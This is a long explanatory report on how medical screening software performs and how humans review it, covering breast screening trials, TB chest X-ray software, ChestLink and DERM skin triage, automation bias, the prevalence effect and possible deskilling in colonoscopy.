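3. The software scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low, and two read it if the score is high.

Disagreements go to arbitration, as do all mammograms with a very high score in the third arrangement. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) states that at least two experts make the final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably refers to decisions to recall women, because in the second and third arrangements one person can clear a mammogram without a second person if the software's result matches. Women can opt out of having AI used on their images, but those who take part don't learn which group they are in.

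Researchers should be able to use EDITH to answer some questions that MASAI couldn't. The trial randomly assigns one of four AI systems to each centre, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Towards the end of the trial, researchers will run the systems on stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. Each centre begins with a short trial period in which two people still read every mammogram. This would be a good time to catch a badly set threshold like the one Kelly and colleagues found in London.

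The accuracy requirements differ from MASAI's. The researchers consider one additional cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI's interim results. Recalls may rise by no more than 2 per 1,000. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so the researchers won't be able to tell how many additional cancers are overdiagnosed until the final analysis, after a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up.

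### Could software clear mammograms alone?

A person looks at every mammogram in MASAI, PRAIM and EDITH. The obvious next step is to let the software clear the low-risk ones by itself, and MASAI's interim data strongly support this. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women whom the software scored from 1 to 7. At 50 mammograms an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. The same readings led to 259 recalls, or 43 for each cancer. Radiologists could have spent that time on the women with a score of 10, of whom one in 14 had cancer.

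Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving every mammogram tagged as normal in PRAIM unread. This would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. In Sweden, the ScreenTrustCAD study also found that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98), according to the review of the field.

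These counts leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, but *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* includes them. Of 949 cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening, 26 (2.7%) had AI scores of 1 to 7, as did 109 of 305 interval cancers. A programme that automatically cleared mammograms with those scores would miss the 26 cancers found at screening. It would add no misses among the 109 interval cancers, because two radiologists had already failed to find them.

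Human readers may also be a weaker safeguard than they seem. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal without showing them the tag. At the same rate, radiologists in the AI group, who could see the tags, would have found about 36 cancers among the mammograms tagged as normal, but they found 20. This is only weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the groups weren't randomised, but radiologists plausibly look less carefully at images tagged as normal. Those in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms without a tag or an alert.

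Automatically clearing images can't cause overdiagnosis, though critics raise this objection, because a woman whose mammogram nobody reads gets no diagnosis from it. Overdiagnosis does weaken one argument for automatic clearing, that the extra cancers found elsewhere outweigh the few missed. If in situ cancers are given little weight, most of PRAIM's gain disappears. The remaining increase in invasive cancers found is too uncertain to outweigh a known loss, even a small one.

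Rare cancers are a more serious problem. A type that makes up 1% of breast cancers would account for two or three of the 244 in MASAI's interim AI group, so software could miss every one without affecting the headline figures. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* breaks down 95 cancers by type. The software missed 2 of 15 invasive lobular cancers, a type that is often hard to see, while at least one human first reader missed 6. That's mildly reassuring about lobular cancer, but there were only four cancers of all the rarer types together. Radiologists miss rare cancers too, but two radiologists may miss different ones, while a single program used across a country will tend to make the same mistake everywhere.

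Swedish radiologists recall some women for a reported symptom, such as a lump, that the mammogram doesn't explain. Such symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. A clinic that cleared images automatically would need another way to identify these women.

Vara's AI models changed three times during PRAIM, so the results are an average across several versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of what appears to be MASAI's software on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version). This update was an improvement, but the next one could be worse for some kinds of cancer, and a clinic might not notice for years if nobody reads the images the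 AI clears.

Having radiologists check a random sample of the scans cleared by software would help in a large enough programme, but a single hospital would find almost no missed cancers this way. England's programme carries out about 2.1 million screenings a year. If software cleared 57% of them and radiologists read a tenth of those, they would find about 20 missed cancers a year at PRAIM's overall rate, so a doubling of the miss rate should be visible within about a year.

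It would be better to test each software update before use. The MASAI researchers are storing their mammograms and the later diagnoses for this purpose, but Victoria's privacy rules prevent the same kind of storage for traffic cameras. Such a test is more reliable for automatic clearing than for AI-assisted reading. Running the new version on stored mammograms shows directly which cancers it would have missed when clearing images alone. If the software only advises radiologists, its effect depends on how they respond to the new version, which stored images can't show.

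## Chest X-rays and skin lesions cleared without a doctor

In the large European breast screening studies, a radiologist still reads every mammogram. For tuberculosis (TB), however, the World Health Organization (WHO) accepts software in place of a human reader of chest X-rays. Manufacturers also sell software that clears ordinary chest X-rays and suspicious skin lesions without a doctor looking at them, much as IDx-DR does with retinal photographs.

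### Tuberculosis screening without a radiologist

TB is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that antibiotics can cure. An estimated 10.8 million people fell ill with it in 2023, but health services diagnosed only 8.2 million, according to WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025). About half of the people with confirmed TB in national surveys report no symptoms, so health services will miss many cases unless they look for them. Chest X-rays can reveal such cases, but many places have few radiologists, or even doctors, to read them.

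The software scores each X-ray. Anyone whose X-ray scores above the threshold gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test, and treatment should start only after a positive result. A false alarm therefore leads to little more than an unnecessary test, while a missed case can leave someone ill and infectious.

In 2021 WHO said that programmes screening people aged 15 and over may use software "in place of human readers", a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence.

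The evidence covered three products, tested on X-rays their manufacturers had never had access to. The evaluators set each product's threshold so that it caught 90% of confirmed TB cases, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* concludes that the two specificities differed little, since both varied a great deal from place to place. The expert panel, which didn't know the products' names, noted that the human readers in these studies may have been more skilled than the general practitioners who often read X-rays in practice. The main drawback is that the software looks only for TB, so it can clear someone who has another serious lung disease.

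In its newest evaluation, announced in June 2025, WHO approved six software products for detecting TB in people aged 15 and over, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still doesn't recommend the software for younger children. Its draft specification for manufacturers (WHO, 2024) covers only software that replaces the human reader, not software that assists one. American mammography law, by contrast, requires a physician to read every image.

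### From a target to a local threshold

In 2014 WHO set a minimum target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a TB triage test, which is used on people who have come to a clinic and may be ill. If 15% of 1,000 such people have TB, a test that just meets the target flags 390 people, and 135 of them (35%) have the disease. In a community where only 1% have TB, the same test flags 306 of 1,000 people, 9 of whom have it, so 33 out of 34 laboratory tests are negative.

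WHO replaced the target in 2025 because countries now screen whole communities. The new document describes three kinds of test. The figures below are for a population in which 1% have TB.

| Kind of screening test | Share of TB cases flagged | Share of all people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone, with high sensitivity and specificity | 90% | 20% |
| Followed by a second screening test | 90% | 40% |
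| Used alone where existing tools can't reach | 60% | 2.5% |

A test that misses four cases in ten would be a poor choice for a well-equipped hospital, but WHO would accept it in places that would otherwise have no screening.

These targets don't specify which score a programme should use as its threshold. The scores aren't probabilities, and the same score can correspond to different risks of TB in different people. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), a study of 52,835 people screened in Uganda, found that men who scored 0.52 had about the same risk of TB as women who scored 0.81.

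At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, the software had an estimated sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 95%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the sensitivity to 90% and cut the specificity to 84%. That works out at roughly 100 extra sputum tests for each additional case. A programme with plenty of tests should probably pay that price, but one that is short of tests might find more cases by screening more people at the higher threshold. This is why WHO recommends that each programme calibrate the software locally. (Separate thresholds by age and sex helped only slightly, raising sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.)

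### People with HIV or scars from past tuberculosis

HIV and past TB are common in many of the places that most need screening. In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025), 37% of the people X-rayed had HIV and 24% had previously had TB.

Past TB can leave scars that look like active disease and cause false alarms. In Uganda, people aged 40 and over were almost three times as likely as younger people to score 0.1 or more, although TB was about equally common in both groups. Sung and colleagues think other lung conditions, including unrecognised past TB, are the likely explanation.

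Advanced HIV causes the opposite error. A badly weakened immune system produces less of the lung damage visible on an X-ray, so a person with TB can have a normal-looking image. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* describes a clinic for advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique, where 116 of 238 patients with X-rays had TB. The software detected 58 of them, a sensitivity of 50%. Of the 143 patients whose X-rays it classed as normal, 43 (30%) had TB.

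Lowering the threshold to flag every X-ray with any abnormality would still have caught only 73 of the 116 TB cases. The clinic found the others because it also screened every patient by other means. Some diagnoses rested on clinical judgement instead of a laboratory result, so the true number of misses may differ somewhat. But it would clearly be unsafe to rule out TB in such patients just because the software had cleared their X-rays.

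### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

An ordinary chest X-ray can show hundreds of things besides TB, and software that clears one has to rule out all of them. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, therefore issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. In effect, it has an extremely low threshold for flagging an abnormality, so its sensitivity is very high and its specificity is poor.

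In a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays, the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, according to Oxipit. A Danish study used X-rays from 1,529 patients, and 1,100 of the X-rays were abnormal. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives a sensitivity of 99.1% for that study. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger comparison with clinicians' reports. The Finnish and Danish counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

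| Study | Share of normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 36% | about 10 of 1,700 (0.6%) |
| Denmark | 28% | about 10 of 130 (8%) |
| Larger comparison | 26.5% | 426 of about 9,800 (4.3%) |

The Danish figure is worse than the Finnish one mostly because the patients were different. Nearly three quarters of the Danish X-rays were abnormal, compared with about half of the Finnish ones. The software also cleared few X-rays in total, so a handful of misses made up a large share of those it cleared.

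Most of the misses were probably minor. In the larger comparison, only 15 of the 426 disagreements (0.15% of the cleared X-rays) were clinically significant. Louis Plesner, who led the Danish study, told AuntMinnie that his group found no X-rays on which the software had made a major mistake.

The Danish study also found that the software's sensitivity was nearly 27 percentage points higher than that of the radiologists' original reports. The comparison isn't fair, because the software flagged 72% of the normal X-rays, and a radiologist who did that would not be useful. Still, when the software wrongly clears a patient's X-ray, a radiologist might have missed the abnormality too. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that another commercial tool had the same or a lower rate of critical misses than radiologists.

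All three studies of ChestLink used old X-rays that doctors had already reported on, so no patient's care depended on the software. In the larger comparison, the clinicians' reports were the reference standard, so an abnormality that both the clinician and the software overlooked counted as agreement. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the Danish researchers suggested hospitals next try the software on new patients while radiologists still review the X-rays it clears.

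ChestLink would reduce radiologists' work modestly. It could have cleared about 18% of all the X-rays in the Finnish study and 11.6% of those from Danish outpatients. The X-rays it can clear are presumably also the ones that radiologists read fastest.

### DERM in England's health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) received more than 650,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of these patients waited longer than the standard 28 days for an answer. Only about 6% of such referrals turn out to be cancer. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to remove some of the other 94% from the queue.

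NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes how DERM works. (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use.) A healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer takes pictures of the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM classifies the lesion as one of several types, such as melanoma or a benign mole, and chooses the more serious type if the lesion has features of two. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. About a quarter of lesions aren't eligible, for example because they are under a nail or covered by hair.

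DERM has a European class III certificate, the highest class for a medical device, and the certificate allows it to work without a clinician's review. Neither NICE nor the NHS has set a minimum sensitivity or specificity in its recommendation. The decision depends on the evidence for the particular product, as it does under the FDA's rules for retinal software.

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists. In DERM-003 the dermatologists saw patients face to face, and in DERM-005 they assessed photographs.

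| | DERM-003 | DERM-005 |
|---|---|---|
| DERM's sensitivity for cancer | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Dermatologists' sensitivity | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| DERM's specificity | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| Dermatologists' specificity | 77.4% | 71.9% |

NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but that doesn't show it is as sensitive. The confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity in DERM-005 was 84.7% to 98.1%, and neither study tested for equivalence. The MASAI breast screening trial, by contrast, had to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers.

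The company's figures from routine NHS use are better, with a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. The calculation included only the 27,747 of 85,955 lesions that were assessed with a recent version of the software and had a usable final outcome.

The dermatology researchers Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticised an earlier set of these data, from two hospital trusts, in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. They point out that DERM assessed only 75% of the 14,500 cases, with no breakdown of why it didn't assess the rest. They also noticed that after a software update, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% at one trust and from 15.5% to 9.7% at the other. An update can't change how many patients have cancer, and they suspect that many patients were still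 waiting for a biopsy and so were recorded as benign.

If the earlier rates had continued, the later records would contain about 460 more cancers than they do. DERM had presumably flagged most of the patients with these missing cancers, since the people it flags are the ones who go on to have biopsies. The missing cancers therefore aren't necessarily errors by the software, but they make the reported sensitivity of 95–100% much less certain.

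NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before any NHS use. The final guidance of May 2025 allows use for three years while the company collects more evidence, and NICE left the recommendations unchanged after a review in March 2026.

In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that DERM would go live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, adding to the 25 trusts that already used it. The company says DERM has found over 25,000 cancers among more than 250,000 patients (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*).

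### What "99.5% correct" leaves out

Skin Analytics says that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer. This is its negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease. With $p$ as the base rate:

$$\text{negative predictive value} = \frac{\text{specificity} \times (1-p)}{\text{specificity} \times (1-p) + (1-\text{sensitivity}) \times p}$$

The company also says that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers. If the 25,000 cancers it has found are 98% of the total, it has missed about 500. It could have missed that many and still been right about 99.5% of the patients it cleared, if it cleared about 100,000.

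The figure is also high partly because most people with a suspicious lesion don't have cancer. The next table is for 10,000 referred patients and software with a specificity of 42%, the value in the company's economic model. The first column gives the software's sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Missed, if 6% have the cancer | Negative predictive value | Missed, if 1% have the cancer | Negative predictive value |
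|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 18 | 99.5% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 80% | 120 | 97.1% | 20 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 300 | 92.9% | 50 | 98.8% |

If 1% of patients have melanoma, software that misses half the melanomas still gives a correct "no melanoma" result 98.8% of the time. Sending everyone home without an examination would be right 99% of the time.

Stanciuc cites a comparison from the consultancy Edge Health in which DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it ruled out melanoma, and dermatologists in face-to-face checks were right 98.9% of the time. The rate of disease was similar in both groups, so DERM's advantage may well be real. But without the number of melanomas in each group, a reader can't tell whether the dermatologists missed a few or a large share.

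The problem will grow if people start using the software earlier. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) introduced DERM Zero, a version for an ordinary smartphone without the special lens, which it wants to offer in pharmacies and community settings. Cancer will be less common there than among patients a GP has referred urgently, so the negative predictive value will tend to be higher even if the software misses a larger share of cancers.

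### Does a dermatologist have to look?

For most patients, NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first, then move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they have set it up. For patients with black or brown skin, both NICE and NHS England recommend a clinician's review throughout the three years. DERM missed no cancers in the company's recent data on these patients, but the numbers are small because skin cancer is much rarer among them.

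The evidence on what a second look adds is mixed. In the two trusts that Anderson and colleagues discuss, dermatologists working for Skin Analytics reviewed every case that DERM marked for discharge and overturned 40–50% of those decisions. Yet no cancers were recorded among the 1,783 patients whom the later version of DERM had classed as safe to discharge. Either the reviewers were far too cautious or some diagnoses had not yet been recorded. NICE's external assessors, using other data, estimated that if DERM alone caught 95% of cancers, a second look would raise this to about 98%.

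According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by dropping the second look. If three quarters of the patients are eligible and 6% of those have cancer, those three percentage points amount to about 13 or 14 more cancers caught by the second look. Keeping it would therefore cost roughly £4,400 and use 67 appointments for each additional cancer caught.

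The second look seems well worth doing to catch a melanoma, which can kill within a few years. It is harder to justify for a basal cell carcinoma, a slow-growing cancer that rarely spreads and made up more than half of the cancers at the two trusts. A trust could limit the second look to lesions that DERM classifies as benign but that resemble a melanoma, though nobody appears to have tested how many cancers that would catch.

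### When the alternative is no reading

The best argument for letting software clear people without a doctor is that a doctor may not be available. The argument is strongest for TB. Even on a pessimistic estimate, the software in Uganda caught about two thirds of TB cases at the manufacturer's threshold. With neither software nor anyone to read the X-rays, a programme would have to rely on another method, such as asking about symptoms, which can't find the half of TB cases that have no symptoms.

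In England, the alternative to having software assess a skin lesion is usually a later appointment with a dermatologist. The country had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies in 2021, and at least ten trusts had no consultant dermatologist. Delays can also harm patients, including those with painful skin conditions who wait behind urgent referrals. But the software has to be about as good as a dermatologist to justify replacing one, whereas in a village without a radiologist, TB software only has to be better than leaving X-rays unread.

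It's also unclear how much of dermatologists' time DERM will save. A patient with psoriasis whom DERM removes from the urgent queue still needs a diagnosis, and NICE's clinical experts worry that many such patients will join the non-urgent queue. A dermatologist could have diagnosed and treated the condition at the first appointment.

### Looking for the people wrongly cleared

Few programmes check a sample of the people they clear, and a shortage of readers doesn't explain why. In Uganda, 83% of participants scored below 0.1, and the researchers didn't ask them for sputum. Sung and colleagues assumed, with support from another Ugandan study, that 0.1% of this group had TB. That would mean about 44 missed cases, compared with 382 found, and a sensitivity of 90% at the lowest threshold. If the true figure were 0.3%, the estimated national rate, there would be about 130 missed cases and a sensitivity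 of 75%.

Testing a random 5,000 of the cleared participants would largely settle which assumption is right, since it should find about 5 cases under the first and 15 under the second. That is a lot of tests for a study that obtained about 7,200 results in total, but a national programme would need to do this only occasionally.

The NHS could do much of the checking for missed skin cancers without new appointments, by matching the records of patients DERM has discharged against later biopsy results and cancer registrations. Breast screening researchers count interval cancers in a similar way. A missed melanoma may not be found for months or years, so the matching has to start early to be useful. NICE's three-year evidence period ends in 2028, but the rollout in South East England runs until 2029.

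## Experiments on people checking a machine's reading

Traffic agencies publish how many flags their reviewers reject, but not how many of the approved ones are wrong. Experimenters can measure these mistakes because they know the right answer for each image and control which suggestion the reviewer sees. Nearly all the experiments with AI have tested doctors. These experiments suggest that people catch many of a machine's errors, but are least reliable when they trust the software and rarely see it fail.

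### Radiologists given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. For each mammogram, the radiologists chose a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

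| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look worse than it was. They scored 4.0 on a measure of how much these suggestions shifted their ratings, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced.

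This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the AI was simulated, so the results may not carry over to a real product. There was also no group that worked without suggestions, so the 60-point drop for inexperienced radiologists is the difference between their performance with correct suggestions and with incorrect ones. Some of that difference comes from the correct suggestions helping them.

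In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, once with software that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and once without. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 19 times out of 30 without the software and 7 times out of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group probably had only three readers, so one reader who trusted the software too readily could account for much of the difference.

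False alarms, the closest medical equivalent of wrong traffic flags, misled mainly beginners in this experiment. In another experiment, they did no harm. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten people read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The tool displayed a score next to each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without AI, but only two did when the tool marked it with scores of 10 and 35 out of 100.

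The harm came from the 14 mammograms with cancers that the tool missed. Readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at them slightly less thoroughly, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

The alarming loss of 32 points came from an unusual test set, in which the tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If software misses 10% of cancers, a loss of 32 points on those lowers overall sensitivity by about 3 points, and a gain of 4 points on the other 90% would more than make up for it. This may be why sensitivity could rise in the MASAI trial even if low scores led radiologists to overlook a few cancers.

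### Why good predictions didn't help

People also give good software too little weight, so automation bias can't fully explain poor human review. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

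The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI didn't use, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average combines effects in opposite directions. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the predicted probability of an abnormality was very low, but made their readings worse when it was intermediate. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, and worsened the readings of those who had correctly been confident that nothing was wrong.

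Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = d \times \log(\text{odds from own reading}) + b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction})$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI is to give that prediction when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An ideal radiologist would have $b = d = 1$ and would calculate the ratio after allowing for what they had already seen. The estimates were $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. The model also fitted best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

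Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it is harmless, and puts the probability of an abnormality at 5%. The AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, and under the fitted model the radiologist moves from 5% to nearly 10%. But if the AI's 30% comes from the same shadow, it adds no information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 5%.

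Giving the machine's reading too little weight couldn't alone have made the radiologists less accurate, because a radiologist who moves part of the way towards the right answer changes a decision only when the change is correct. But counting the same evidence twice can move their judgment away from the right answer.

A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Neither mistake seems to come from unfamiliarity with the AI, because the radiologists had read about its performance, studied 50 examples and passed a comprehension test before starting. However, the experiment used old cases and a research model published in 2019. A stronger AI might help more, because fewer of its predictions would fall in the uncertain middle range.

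### People miss what they rarely see

Even without software, people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), people searched for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of displays, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%.

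The prevalence effect occurs when a target almost never appears. Because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, people learn to give it sooner and stop searching before they have looked everywhere.

Training doesn't remove the effect, since newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). The miss rate can be even higher for extremely rare items. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

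Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* explains that common targets cause the opposite problem, more false positives. A reviewer's errors therefore depend on how common offences are among the flagged images, which can be very different from how common they are on the road.

### When false flags are the rare targets

Reviewers in Queensland and Victoria reject about 96% of flags, so genuine offences are rare among the images they see. The prevalence effect should make these reviewers too quick to reject, which lets some offenders go but protects innocent drivers. In Miami-Dade, deputies rejected at most about 19% of the school bus videos. They mostly saw real offences and had to notice the occasional exception, such as a car on the far side of a raised median. The prevalence effect would make these reviewers too quick to approve.

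More accurate software could therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors. Suppose reviewers overlook false flags as often as Wolfe's volunteers overlooked tools, and approve every correct flag:

| False flags per 1,000 flags | Share of false flags approved | Wrong fines | Share of fines that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 11% | 48 | 8.0% |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 52% | 5 | 0.5% |

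The reviewers get much worse at catching false flags, but wrong fines still fall because there are far fewer false flags to catch. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers who catch 99% of false flags today may not do so after an upgrade, but this is no reason to prefer bad software.

The percentages in the table are only an illustration, since judging whether an object in a driver's hand is a phone differs from searching for a tool in clutter. A reviewer already knows roughly where to look, which should help. But if the flag makes the reviewer expect a phone, automation bias and the prevalence effect would both push the reviewer toward seeing one.

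### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Using software for a long time might also weaken people's ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

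Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

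The study was observational, and the patients also changed, so it does not establish that the software made doctors worse at finding adenomas, which would be a serious harm. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients in the comparison had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women.

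Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the drop (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because this time can strongly affect how many adenomas a doctor finds.

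With the AI switched on, doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. Doctors may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for. Or adenomas may have been less common among the later patients, in which case the software raised the detection rate by about three percentage points and nobody lost any skill.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time are an unlikely explanation, because experienced doctors' skills wouldn't change much in a few months. The same argument makes a rapid loss of skill less plausible. Any real effect seems more likely to have been on attention, which can change much faster. The most serious findings didn't become rarer. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost unchanged, and doctors found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before.

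In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which doctors practise a task less because software does it reliably. They don't consider skill reallocation harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

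A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The trial is apparently the Norwegian one reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

If the Polish effect is real, it may also make AI look better in trials than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this could happen when the doctors in the comparison group have become used to AI. MASAI could have the same problem, since its radiologists read mammograms both with and without AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used the software before.

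### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Reading the image before seeing the software's result should help reviewers form their own opinion, but it evidently doesn't stop them from combining the two opinions badly. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it. When the researchers combined this group with another that had also read the same X-rays both ways, the AI still worsened the readings of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong. In the PRAIM study, an alert that appeared only after the radiologist's own judgement helped to find cancers, but the study didn't compare this with showing the alert from the start.

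A traffic agency would find this remedy awkward to use. Its reviewers see only images the software has flagged, so they know what it concluded before they look. The agency would have to mix in unflagged images.

Laboratory experiments give some support for planting test images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't work, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that worked was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

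For a system like Miami-Dade's, a burst would consist mostly of false flags. The side effect would be that reviewers reject more genuine offences, a price worth paying if wrong fines are much worse than missed ones. (Planted images used only as a hidden test, without feedback, shouldn't be expected to improve reviewers.)

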